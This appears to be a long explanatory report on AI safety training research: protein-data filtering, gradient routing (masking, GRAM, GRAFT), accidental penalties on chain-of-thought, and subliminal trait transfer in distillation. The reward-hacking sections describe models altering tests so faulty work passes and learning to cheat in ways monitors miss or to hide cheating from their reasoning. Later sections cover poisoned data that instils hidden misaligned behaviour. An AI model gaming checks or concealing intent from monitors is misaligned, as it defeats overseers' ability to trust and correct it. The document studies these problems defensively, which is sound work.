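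Some general-purpose chatbots now also have this kind of knowledge. In *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, Tu (2026) gave 22 language models the beginnings of 668 little-studied proteins and asked for the next amino acid. Claude Fable 5.2 was right 54% of the time, but only 9% when the order of the amino acids was shuffled. It did better than every open protein model in the comparison. The proteins came from bacteria and archaea, so the test doesn't show how much Claude has learned about viruses. Anthropic can monitor how people use Claude, and the seven open-weight chatbots that Tu tested showed no sign of the ability, so filters on specialised protein models still cover much of what people can download and modify.

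Maiwald and colleagues conclude that restricting access to the models or the data may be necessary. When they removed only some virus families from the training data, performance fell mainly on those families, so training on the other viruses did not make up for the missing data. This result is encouraging for data controls, because a model trained without data on a dangerous virus would probably remain worse at predicting its proteins.

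Two of the study's researchers had already joined others in proposing such controls for a narrow range of new data, while leaving most biological data open. The controls would not fully prevent a model from regaining the lost ability to predict viral mutations, because further training on data that the filter allows also recovered part of it. They would also come too late for the hundreds of thousands of viral sequences that Maiwald and colleagues took from a public database.

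## Knowledge and habits confined to removable parts of a network

Most text lacks the reliable labels that protein sequences have, and any dangerous passage that a filter misses can affect the whole model. Filtering also withholds the same knowledge from every user, including virologists who have a good reason to want it. Gradient routing is meant to ease both problems. The developer keeps the dual-use text in the training data but lets it update only a reserved part of the network, then switches that part off. Researchers have also used the technique to isolate a model's habit of cheating on tasks that a computer scores.

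### How selective gradient masking works

Alex Cloud and other researchers introduced gradient routing in 2024. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) tested an improved version called selective gradient masking.

A language model is a stack of blocks. Each block contains attention heads, which combine information from different positions in the text, and hidden units, which process each position separately. Shilov and colleagues reserved a few heads and units in every block for the forget domain. In their largest model, they reserved 1 of 32 heads and 64 of 4,096 units per block.

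This divides the parameters into a main part and a reserved part. An ordinary training update changes both:

θ_main ← θ_main − η · g_main

θ_reserved ← θ_reserved − η · g_reserved

Here g is the gradient for each part, and η (eta) is the step size. When a training text comes from the forget domain, the software calculates both gradients but then sets g_main to zero, so the text changes only the reserved part.

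The developer labels only the texts that a classifier is confident about and leaves the rest unlabelled. Training treats the three groups differently:

| Text | Reserved part while the model reads it | Parameters the text updates |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as forget domain | on | reserved only |
| Unlabelled | on | all |
| Labelled as retain domain | off | main only |

Switching the reserved part off for retain-domain texts trains the main part to work alone. Otherwise, the main part might depend on the reserved units for ordinary language, and removing them would damage the whole model. When training ends, the developer removes the reserved part by setting θ_reserved to zero.

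The 2024 version blocked the learning signal as it passed back through the network. This distorted the updates to parameters that were supposed to learn from the text, and some parameters outside the reserved part could still learn from it. Selective gradient masking lets the signal through, then discards only the gradients computed for the main part.

### Why mislabelled text mostly stays out of the main part

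Training on unlabelled text updates every parameter, so the main part could learn from a biology article that the classifier missed. It usually learns less than one might expect, because the reserved part has already learned much of the article's content.

In an invented example, a network's answer to a biology question is m + r, where m comes from the main part of the network and r from the reserved part. The correct answer is 10, the loss is (10 − m − r)², and m and r both start at 0. Labelled biology texts update only r, and raise it to 9. When an unlabelled biology text arrives, the error is 1, so the gradient for m is −2. In an ordinary model with no reserved part, the error would be 10 and the gradient −20, so the same text would change m ten times as much.

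The reserved part may also receive a larger share of each update, an effect called absorption. The gradient for a weight is proportional to the activity of the unit that feeds into it. Units that have learned biology are active when the model processes text about biology, so the weights they feed into change more.

Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption in a model with 64 million parameters, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain. They turned off all masking and measured how strongly new stories would update each part, relative to the size of its parameters. Spanish stories mainly updated the reserved part and English stories the main part, but the main part's updates from Spanish were only slightly weaker than those from English. The size of the gradients can't fully explain why the main part learned so little Spanish, so the researchers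 suspect that their direction matters too.

To measure how much did reach it, they deliberately left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled. With 20% unlabelled, the model read 144 million tokens of Spanish without any masking. After the researchers removed the reserved part, it predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 tokens. They call the ratio of these two numbers leakage:

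leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

A data filter has 100% leakage by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. With selective gradient masking, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% even when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled, and it fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. If that trend continued, the method would suit large models well, because they may need fewer examples to learn a subject from text that a filter missed. But these models were tiny, and Spanish is much easier to tell apart from English than dangerous biology is from ordinary biology.

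The protection weakened the model's English. When 1% of the Spanish was unlabelled, the model with masking finished training about as good at English as a model trained on filtered data was 80% of the way through its training.

### Removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia

For a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, with biology as the forget domain. Wikipedia's own software had scored each article for 64 topics, and the researchers assigned each article to its highest-scoring topic. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the tokens, or about 137 million. They labelled 10% of the other articles as retain domain and left the rest unlabelled.

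They introduced no artificial errors this time because the labels were already imperfect. An article about a disease or a chemical might contain plenty of biology without being labeled as a biology article. For comparison, they trained models on data filtered in two ways. The narrow filter removed only the biology articles, and the broad filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science.

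The model with masking was worse at predicting biology than either filtered model. On the related subjects, it did better than the broadly filtered model but worse than the narrowly filtered one. It had therefore learned some medicine and chemistry from articles that the broad filter would have removed, but less biology from them than the narrowly filtered model did. The main advantage of masking over filtering is that it can keep a medical article and direct some of its biology into the removable part, whereas a filter has to keep or discard the whole article.

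On general topics, such as history and culture, both filtered models did slightly better than an unfiltered one, because their training spread the same computing power over fewer subjects. The model with masking did slightly worse. A developer using masking would need about 6% more computing power to reach the same loss on general knowledge.

The researchers then fine-tuned each model on an even mix of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as the unfiltered model did. They included RMU, the unlearning method that Rathi and Radford had also tested.

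| Method | Biology text needed to recover |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million tokens |
| Narrow filter | 85 million tokens |
| Broad filter | 92 million tokens |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million tokens |

Recovery after masking took seven times as much text as after RMU, and about two-thirds as much biology as the original training data contained. This is strong evidence that most of the knowledge was gone and not just suppressed, but it doesn't show that masking is more durable than filtering. Masking's lead over the narrow filter was only 25 training steps out of 350, and some of that may reflect the masked model's slightly weaker general ability. Shilov and colleagues also compared the masked model with a narrowly filtered one that they had stopped training early to match its general ability, and the two recovered at the same rate in the later stages.

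The models were too small for a meaningful score on WMDP, the test of dangerous knowledge used in *Deep Ignorance*, so these results are based only on loss. Biology also makes up a much larger share of Wikipedia than weapons-related text would of a real training set, so the reserved part had far more labelled examples to learn from. Shilov and colleagues expect their models to share the weakness that O'Brien and colleagues found in filtered models, which could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

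### Separate modules for separate subjects

A developer can get both a knowledgeable version and a safe version from one training run by saving the model before removing the reserved part. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends this to several subjects at once with a method called GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules.

GRAM adds a small module for each dual-use subject to every block of the network, alongside the large set of hidden units that handles everything else, the core. If h is the input to this layer, the output is

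h_out = Σ mᵢ · Eᵢ(h)

E₁ is the core, and the other Eᵢ are the modules. Each mᵢ is a switch set to 1 or 0, and m₁ is always 1. If the modules cover virology (E₂), cybersecurity (E₃), nuclear physics (E₄) and a specialised programming language (E₅), the same copy of the model would compute E₁(h) for a member of the public and E₁(h) + E₂(h) for a vetted virologist.

During training, the labels determine which modules are active. On a batch of virology text, the core and the virology module both run. The module always learns from the batch, while the core learns from it with a probability that the developer chooses. A higher probability makes the complete model better at virology, but the model also retains more virology knowledge when the module is off. On a batch of general text, the core always learns. Occasionally the software switches on a random module so that the core learns to work with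 or without it.

Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of the four subjects. The fourth was Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for a company's private code. In these models, half the batches on the four subjects also updated the core.

### Measuring a missing ability in computing power

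A model that has never read about virology can still predict much of a virology paper, because it knows English and general science. Roland and colleagues therefore compare each model with an ordinary one trained on all the data. Let S(ℓ) be the number of training steps the ordinary model needed to reach a loss of ℓ on some subject. Then

compute ratio = S(loss of the model being tested) / S(final loss of the ordinary model)

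Suppose the ordinary model trained for 10,000 steps, and the model being tested has the same virology loss as the ordinary model had after 6,000 steps. The tested model's compute ratio on virology is then 0.6. Ideally, the ratio would be at least 1 for every subject the model should know and 0 for every subject it shouldn't, but even perfect filtering leaves the ratio for the latter well above 0.

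The researchers first tried GRAM on a collection of children's stories with 48 themes, four of which had their own modules. They compared it with five models trained on filtered data. One model's data excluded all four themes, and each of the other models' data included just one of the four.

| Average compute ratio | Filtering, five training runs | GRAM, one training run |
|---|---|---|
| General stories | 0.96 | 0.94 |
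| Themes the model should know | 0.96 | 0.95 |

Removal also worked about as well as filtering. With only the module for stories about alien encounters switched on, GRAM had a ratio of 0.61 on stories about deadlines, and filtering had 0.65.

The results for the four real subjects were similar. GRAM came close to five separately filtered models on both the subjects it kept and those it removed, using a fifth of the computing power. Its four modules can also be switched on or off in 2⁴ = 16 combinations, while filtering would need a separate training run for each combination. Virology performance held up when the other three modules were also on, although the model had never trained with all of them active.

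A simpler method did about as well in most of these tests. The researchers trained a model on general text only, froze it, and then trained a small add-on for each subject using LoRA, a common fine-tuning technique. The add-ons matched GRAM when used one at a time but interfered with each other when several were used together. A company that needs only a few fixed versions and has good labels might therefore prefer LoRA. Roland and colleagues caution that their small datasets favoured LoRA, since the add-ons may lack the capacity to learn from larger datasets.

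GRAM had a clear advantage when the researchers hid half of the labels. The filter and LoRA had to treat unlabelled text as general text, so any dual-use text in it trained the shared parameters. GRAM trained on it with every module switched on. The table shows the average compute ratio on the removed subjects, where lower is better:

| Method | Removed subjects, half the labels missing |
|---|---|
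| Filtering | 0.85 |
| LoRA | 0.85 |
| GRAM | 0.60 |

Roland and colleagues attribute the difference to absorption, as Shilov and colleagues did, but haven't tested that explanation directly.

### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

The researchers repeated the experiment at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with larger training sets for larger models. They kept virology and removed the other three subjects. The compute ratio on the removed subjects fell with size for both GRAM and filtering, while performance on general text and virology stayed close to the ordinary model's. They think the likely reason is that small models mostly learn general features of language, which carry over from other text, while large ones also learn specialised facts found only in the missing data. Filtering medicine out of the training data for text models, and viruses out of the data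 for protein models, produced the same widening gap.

GRAM's virology score at 5 billion parameters was suspiciously high compared with the trend, and Roland and colleagues attribute this to their training settings. They trained only one model per method at each of the two largest sizes, so those results are less certain than the others.

Larger models also seemed more resistant to fine-tuning, but partly because of how they were tested. The researchers used the same 512 passages on each subject for every model, about 500,000 tokens in all, which is a smaller fraction of the larger models' training data. It is also a small amount of text for an attacker. Shilov and colleagues' much smaller model recovered its biology knowledge only after 92 million tokens, so a test with 500,000 is weak evidence of how well the models would resist someone willing to collect more.

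### Serving different users from one model

A user who gets past refusal training and classifiers can access everything the model has learned. With GRAM, a user who jailbroke the public version could access only what the core had learned, because the virology module wouldn't be running. The company would still have to verify who qualifies for the module, and a vetted user could misuse it or share an account.

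A developer could also delete the modules before publishing a model's weights. For a closed model, the company has to keep the modules on its servers, so someone who stole the full set of weights would also get the dual-use knowledge. Filtering the training data avoids this risk because the knowledge isn't in the weights.

No published test covers a model that has gone through the later training that turns it into a chatbot. Roland and colleagues don't know whether instruction tuning or reinforcement learning would strengthen the separation between modules or erode it. They also acknowledge that some dangerous abilities may overlap too much with useful ones to be separated from them, and that adding GRAM to a large company's training software would take considerable work.

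### Why penalties can teach a model to cheat undetected

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, software scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. If the scoring has a flaw, the model may learn to exploit it. Researchers call this reward hacking. For example, a model trained to write code might change the tests so that its faulty code passes.

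Developers can run a monitor that flags suspected cheating, and then penalise the flagged attempts or discard them. Both responses work badly if the monitor consistently misses some kinds of cheating. A common training method compares each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same task. Suppose a model makes four attempts. Two are honest failures with a reward of 0, and two are cheats with a reward of 1, of which the monitor catches one. Leaving out a scaling step, the table shows how strongly each attempt's behaviour is encouraged (+) or discouraged (−):

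| Attempt | No intervention | Penalty of 2 points | Flagged attempts discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest failures | −0.50 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Cheat that the monitor catches | +0.50 | −1.00 | not used |
| Cheat that the monitor misses | +0.50 | +1.00 | +0.67 |

In this example, the penalty doubles the encouragement for undetected cheating, and discarding the flagged attempt also increases that encouragement. A model that can learn which kinds of cheating the monitor misses will tend to switch to those.

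*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents GRAFT, a method that uses the monitor to decide which parameters each attempt updates, without changing the reward. GRAFT freezes a trained model's original parameters and adds two small sets of equal size, one permanent and one removable. Unflagged attempts update both sets, while flagged attempts update only the removable one, which the researchers delete after training.

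An update from a flagged attempt is also twice as large as usual. Only one of the two sets learns from it, so doubling the update keeps the total encouragement about the same. With smaller updates, the model would learn less from the cheating that the monitor catches than from the cheating it misses, and the monitor would act as a hidden penalty.

Undetected cheats can still update the permanent set, but the model gains nothing by choosing them over detected ones, since both earn the full reward. To make sure the permanent set works on its own, the researchers also train it separately, usually on similar tasks with no opportunity to cheat.

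### Cheating at an arithmetic game

Ward and colleagues tested GRAFT on Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. The model played Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, using each number once. It returned both an answer and a program to test it, and earned the full reward if the answer passed, so it could cheat by altering the test. The monitor caught every attempt to replace the test with one that always passes, but missed all other cheating, such as removing the rule that each number must be used exactly once.

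| Model | Attempts that involved cheating |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% |
| No intervention | most |
| Penalty for flagged attempts | about 26% |
| GRAFT without routing | about 22% |
| GRAFT, removable set still in place | up to 38% |
| GRAFT, removable set deleted | 1.6% |

After training with the penalty, the model completely stopped the kind of cheating that the monitor could detect. Instead, it cheated by removing the rule about using each number once. A developer who relied on the monitor would have concluded that the model never cheated. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference.

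With GRAFT, the undetectable kinds of cheating never became common, and deleting the removable set eliminated nearly all of the detectable kind. The model also improved at the game itself, succeeding about 16 percentage points more often than before reinforcement learning in a version where cheating was impossible. "GRAFT without routing" in the table is a control in which every attempt updated both sets. It reached the same success rate but cheated far more, so the benefit came from routing and not just from deleting some parameters.

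The removable set seems to have learned a fairly general tendency to cheat. On a different collection of programming problems, the model cheated 39.6% of the time with the set in place and 9.9% without it, close to the 11.5% rate before reinforcement learning. Much of this cheating was of a kind that hadn't been possible in the Countdown game. But the tendency didn't carry over to four variants of the two programming tests with less familiar instructions, where the model cheated about as often as it had before training. Deleting the set made the model 3 to 7 percentage points worse at the tasks in these variants.

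GRAFT's advantage over other methods also depended on the task. Inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction during training and leave it out afterwards, did as well as GRAFT when only half of the Countdown problems allowed cheating.

### Penalising, discarding and routing in smaller tests

To compare routing with discarding flagged attempts, Ward and colleagues trained a model with 135 million parameters on six simple tasks. In one, the model answered questions such as what colour a banana is. The flawed scoring gave extra reward for the words "actually", "exactly", "quite" and "indeed", and the monitor detected all of them except "indeed". A model trained with a penalty consistently answered with "indeed".

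Penalising flagged attempts and discarding them had similar results across the six tasks. The models still cheated, but almost always in ways the monitor missed. GRAFT led to the least cheating of any method and improved performance on the intended tasks. These tests combined routing with a penalty because it was hard to design similar tasks without opportunities to cheat. The researchers penalised flagged attempts when they trained the permanent set alone, which was only a small part of the training.

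GRAFT often left models worse at the intended task than a penalty did, probably because some useful skills ended up in the removable set. In a harder version of one task, the model cheated on every attempt, so there were no honest successes for the permanent set to learn from. A penalty did slightly better there because it pushed the model to try something else.

### Routing recorded examples of cheating

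The largest experiment used fine-tuning on recorded examples instead of reinforcement learning. Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, on coding sessions produced by advanced models. Half of the sessions involved cheating, and only a fifth of those were labelled. Filtering out the labelled sessions would have left a training set in which about 44% of the sessions still involved cheating.

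The researchers then gave the model 99 new tasks, with instructions to cheat:

| Training | Tasks on which the model cheated |
|---|---|
| None | about 30% |
| Only honest sessions (a perfect filter) | about 30% |
| All sessions, GRAFT without routing | about 80% |
| All sessions, GRAFT | 0% |

GRAFT also solved about as many tasks honestly as perfect filtering did. Routing suppressed a tendency that the model already had, which filtering the new data could not remove. Ward and colleagues note that a model that ignores its instructions may not be desirable in practice, and use the test only to show how thoroughly routing suppressed the tendency.

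The results were less clear without those instructions. Cheating stayed below about 5% with nearly every method, and GRAFT solved more tasks without routing than with it. The researchers trained only one model per method, and 99 tasks are too few to detect small differences.

It is also unclear why routing works on cheating that the monitor misses. In the Countdown game, training may have done little to encourage new ways of cheating, because the detectable kind already earned the full reward. This can't explain the coding experiment, where the examples were fixed in advance. There, the removable set may already have made cheating so likely that further examples taught the permanent set little, as in the invented biology example. Absorption could also have contributed, but Ward and colleagues' exploratory tests on simple tasks did not show the strong separation of gradients that Shilov and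 colleagues had reported.

Ward and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which penalties fail, and the monitors they used in reinforcement learning were simple rules. Their results show that a penalty can teach a model to avoid detection, but not how often this happens when companies train their models.

### Google's accidental penalty

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives a monitor a chance to spot an intention to cheat. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this written reasoning as well.

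Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results of a small run that did not contribute to any released model. Cheng (2026) quotes them in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to cheating in the written reasoning | fell by 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with cheating | rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

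A developer who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was cheating much less. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, the model took about four times as many shortcuts without mentioning them in its reasoning at the end as at the beginning (36.4% × 1.26 / 11.2%). In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty caused the decline.

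Google gives this incident as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. As in Ward and colleagues' experiments, the penalty changed what a monitor could detect more than it changed the behaviour. Ward and colleagues did not test monitors that rely on written reasoning, so it is unknown whether routing would have worked better in Google's case.

OpenAI had warned of the same effect in March 2025, when it found that models under strong supervision of their reasoning can learn to hide their intentions and keep misbehaving. Such accidents have happened at Anthropic too, and Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises the company for several of them. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, another name for written reasoning.

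The damage may depend on how strong the pressure is and how long it lasts. In May 2026 OpenAI reported that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 mini, but found no clear decline in monitors' ability to read it. OpenAI could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still aims to avoid grading reasoning because it expects that enough pressure would make the reasoning less informative.

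## Traits that pass through filtered training data

Data filters and gradient routing both depend on recognising text that would teach a model something unwanted. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from text that shows no sign of it. Alex Cloud and colleagues described the effect in July 2025, and Nature published their study in April 2026. The effect arises in distillation, the common practice of training one model (the student) on the output of another (the teacher).

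### Owls in lists of numbers

In the main experiment, the teacher had a system prompt (a standing instruction) to love owls, and it then continued lists of random numbers. When Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, they discarded any answer containing anything except three-digit numbers and separators. The researchers fine-tuned the student on the remaining lists, starting from the same base model as the teacher. The student never received the instruction about owls.

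After training, Cloud and colleagues' student models mentioned owls over 60% of the time, compared with about 12% for a model without that training, according to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*. Traits also passed through code and step-by-step solutions to maths problems.

Student models trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher also gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations, according to Nature Asia's Japanese summary. Hughes's news report, *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*, takes its headline from one of these answers.

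Fine-tuning on any list of numbers might change a model's preferences, so researchers also train control students on lists from a teacher given no special instruction. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) used this control with five open-weight models in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*. Lists from teachers instructed to favour an animal raised the probability that the student would name that animal by 3.0 percentage points on average, while the control lists raised it by 0.03. The effect was much smaller than in the original experiment.

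### Learning digits from random noise

Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in a small network that reads handwritten digits. Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated that experiment 100 times in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. The network has one output for each of the ten digits and three extra outputs that mean nothing. The teacher learns to recognise digits using only the digit outputs. The student starts from the same initial parameters, but sees only images of random noise and learns to match only the teacher's three extra outputs.

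The students then recognised 55% of real digits on average, compared with about 10% for guessing. No content filter could have prevented this, because the training data contained no digits.

### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain these results. If a student starts from the same parameters as its teacher, a small enough training step towards the teacher's outputs, on any data, cannot move the student further from the teacher, as measured by the teacher's training objective. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) describe the core of the proof as a first-order expansion, which replaces each small change with a straight-line approximation.

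Let θ₀ be the shared parameters, L the teacher's loss on its own objective (for example, preferring owls) and g the gradient of L at θ₀. The teacher takes one small training step of size η:

Δ_teacher = −η · g

Let J be the table of numbers showing how much each output on the unrelated data changes when each parameter changes. The teacher's step changes those outputs by about J · Δ_teacher. A student that starts at θ₀ and takes a small step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's will move by

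Δ_student = κ · Jᵀ · J · Δ_teacher

where κ is a positive step size and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. The effect on the teacher's loss is

L(θ₀ + Δ_student) ≈ L(θ₀) + g · Δ_student = L(θ₀) − (κ/η) · ‖J · Δ_teacher‖²

The last term subtracts a squared length, which is never negative, so the student's step cannot raise the teacher's loss. The step lowers the loss whenever the teacher's training has changed its outputs on the unrelated data, whatever that data is about.

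In an invented example, a teacher and a student start as identical models with two parameters, a and b, both set to 0. A model's liking for owls is a, and its output on an unrelated task is a + b. Training on owls raises the teacher's a to 0.1, which also raises its output on the unrelated task to 0.1. The student is then trained to match that output. This training changes both parameters equally, so a and b each rise to 0.05, and the student gains half the teacher's liking for owls without having trained on owls.

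Now suppose the student is a different model, whose unrelated output is b − a. Training it to output 0.1 raises b to 0.05 and lowers a to −0.05, which weakens its preference for owls. In general, different models have different tables J, so the squared length in the formula becomes a product that can be positive, negative or close to zero.

The theorem covers only one small step, but real distillation takes many. Kitkana and Arora checked whether the student's updates kept pointing in a direction that would also improve digit recognition. They did on 78% of steps, but only slightly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. When the researchers removed this shared component from the updates, the student matched the teacher's extra outputs just as well, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10%. Zhang and Chen found that transfer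 weakened when the teacher had moved too far from the starting point, as expected from an approximation that holds only near that point.

### Where the signal lies

Cloud and colleagues found that transfer largely fails when the teacher and student come from different model families. If the numbers contained a general code for owls, any capable model could learn it, so the signal seems to depend on how the numbers interact with a particular set of parameters. That would explain why reading the numbers doesn't reveal it.

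In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose that the instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's internal activity in a certain direction, much as steering does. In their account, this shift makes the teacher favour the animal and slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student with the same parameters can imitate the numbers by learning a similar shift, which also gives it the preference. When the researchers kept the instruction but cancelled the shift while the teacher wrote its lists, students acquired almost none of the trait. The mechanism also helps predict which traits will transfer. Steering could not make one model favour raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and none of those preferences passed to its students.

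The signal may be concentrated in a few token positions. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes earlier work that traced it to rare positions where teachers with different traits would write different tokens, and reports that leaving these positions out of the training loss removed most of the transfer.

A teacher model may not be needed to instil a trait. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) changed models' favourite animals by choosing which uniformly random numbers counted in training. The most effective numbers differed between models, and even between versions of a model trained with different random seeds. These results are preliminary, but they fit the idea that the numbers have no fixed meaning.

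### Transfer between different models

Traits can pass between models that don't share a starting point. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested pairs of small language models that varied in what they shared. They counted how often a student became more likely than every control student to name the teacher's favourite animal. By chance, this would rarely happen in more than about 5% of runs.

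| What teacher and student shared | Runs that beat every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same pretrained model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial parameters only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of pretraining data only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 points |

Traits can pass between different models, but the effect is usually weak. Even between models with the same initial parameters, most of the effect disappeared if they had been pretrained on the data in a different order. Transfer depends mostly on the models having the same parameters when fine-tuning begins, as in the theorem. The strongest transfer between different models often came after long training that also damaged the students' general language ability.

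Tang and colleagues also found that the form of the signal varies between model families. Cloud and colleagues had shuffled the numbers across a teacher's answers, which sharply reduced transfer and suggested that the order of the numbers mattered. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones, matching only how often each number came first in the teacher's lists. This preserved 40–92% of the transfer in one model family and 5–36% in another.

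Using different models as teacher and student may offer less protection in another kind of distillation, where the student writes the text and learns from the probabilities that the teacher gives to each possible next token. Tang and colleagues removed mentions of the chosen animal from the text, but a preference for bears still passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Much of the signal was in the teacher's probabilities for animal names, which a filter applied only to the text does not check.

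### When the effect is weak

Results from other open-weight models are mixed. Nief and colleagues found subliminal learning in Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.1. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that prompting the teacher produced meaningful transfer in only one of four models and failed for more complex ideas, such as "AI is superior to humans".

The effect can also depend on the student's system prompt. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a student gave wolves as its answer 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in training, but only 12.9% of the time with an empty one. The untrained model gave that answer 8.9% of the time. A developer who tested the student only with an empty system prompt could miss most of the change.

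Nief and colleagues concluded that the effect was an artefact of LoRA, the add-on method of fine-tuning. The add-on's rank limits the number of independent directions in which it can change each part of the model. They found the most transfer at medium ranks and none when they fine-tuned the whole model.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) showed that this conclusion was wrong. Nief and colleagues had used the same training step size at every rank. With the step size tuned separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest rank. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher with a preference for cats, a student with a rank-1 add-on named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. Repeating a small set of lists many times was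 much less effective than adding new ones.

Most demonstrations of trait transfer still need a lot of data, usually tens of thousands of examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026). A small pilot that finds no transfer is therefore weak evidence that a larger training run will be safe.

Most of this research concerns simple preferences, a limitation that Cloud and colleagues acknowledged in their study, according to Nature Asia. *Beyond Owls* (2026) instead tested an ability, counting letters. The teacher was 97.6% accurate, and its students trained on its answers to ordinary instructions. A student with the same base model as the teacher scored higher than a control student's 26.6%, but far below the teacher. A student from a different model family scored 9.5%, about the same as its control's 9.3%.

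### Attempted remedies

Yanagisawa and colleagues developed a method called liminal training, which penalises the student for moving away from the original model's predictions:

loss = ordinary loss + λ(t) · (distance from the original predictions)

The weight λ(t) stays at 1 for the first of three passes through the data, then falls steadily to 0. This schedule is meant to block the trait early in training, when students often acquire it, and leave time to learn the intended task.

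On number lists, liminal training reduced the average increase in naming the favourite animal from 3.0 percentage points to 0.2. On written solutions to maths problems, it reduced the increase from 3.32 points to 0.85, while the students' maths scores improved by 22.2 points instead of 23.0. Some models did worse than average, with one still gaining 4.14 points on the trait and another losing 7.3 points of its improvement in maths. Paraphrasing the prompts and freezing some of the model's layers worked less consistently.

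Liminal training did not work on the digit network. Kitkana and Arora found that students trained with it still recognised 49% of digits, compared with 55% for students trained without it. Its penalty delayed learning, which then sped up as the penalty faded.

Feng and colleagues' results are also hard to reconcile with those of Yanagisawa and colleagues. Feng's group found that penalising changes to the parameters strengthened transfer, apparently because the penalty favours simple changes and a preference for cats is a simple change. In a related experiment, a stronger penalty on changes to the model's predictions also increased transfer. The two studies had some models in common but used different penalties and amounts of data, and it is unclear which difference matters. For now, a developer can't assume that keeping a student close to its original state will prevent transfer.

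Other remedies target a particular trait. Inoculation prompting, which Ward and colleagues also tested, puts the teacher's instruction into the student's training examples to make the student less likely to absorb the trait. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) notes that its success can depend on how precisely the prompt names the trait. Liu, Dong and colleagues instead limit how far training can move the student along a direction associated with the trait (*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, 2026). *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) points out that existing preventive methods such as inoculation require knowing which trait is being transferred. They therefore offer little help against a trait the developer doesn't suspect.

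Using a teacher from a different model family avoids the strongest form of transfer through text. Mixing data from several teachers can also help.

### What a content filter can certify

Filtering the text alone cannot guarantee that data written by a related model is free of that model's traits. Developers also need to know which model wrote the data, test that model for unwanted behaviour, and test the model trained on the data. Traits are more likely to pass through when a company distils one version of a model into another from the same base than when it uses an unrelated teacher.

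Closer reading can sometimes reveal the trait. In experiments on "phantom transfer", teacher models with a preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, answered ordinary questions. A language model told which preference to look for removed suspicious answers, but the preference still passed to student models, including some from other model families. Feng and colleagues report that later work found subtle traces in the remaining text that people and language models could often identify. A better filter might have caught these traces, but not the signal in the digit experiment.

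A teacher model can also pass on a preference by choosing training data, even if it writes none of that data. In an experiment by Feng and colleagues, a model that preferred owls selected answers from existing collections, and student models trained on those answers also came to prefer owls. Using language models to filter training data could therefore introduce traits as well as remove them, although this experiment deliberately selected for the trait.

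A developer also can't always judge one dataset separately from the rest. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that harmful examples with almost no effect on their own could create a hidden behaviour when mixed with clean ones. In one experiment, a small model gave misaligned answers 7% of the time after training on the harmful examples alone, about the same as before training. After training on a mixture containing only 20% harmful examples, it did so 16% of the time when given a particular prompt.

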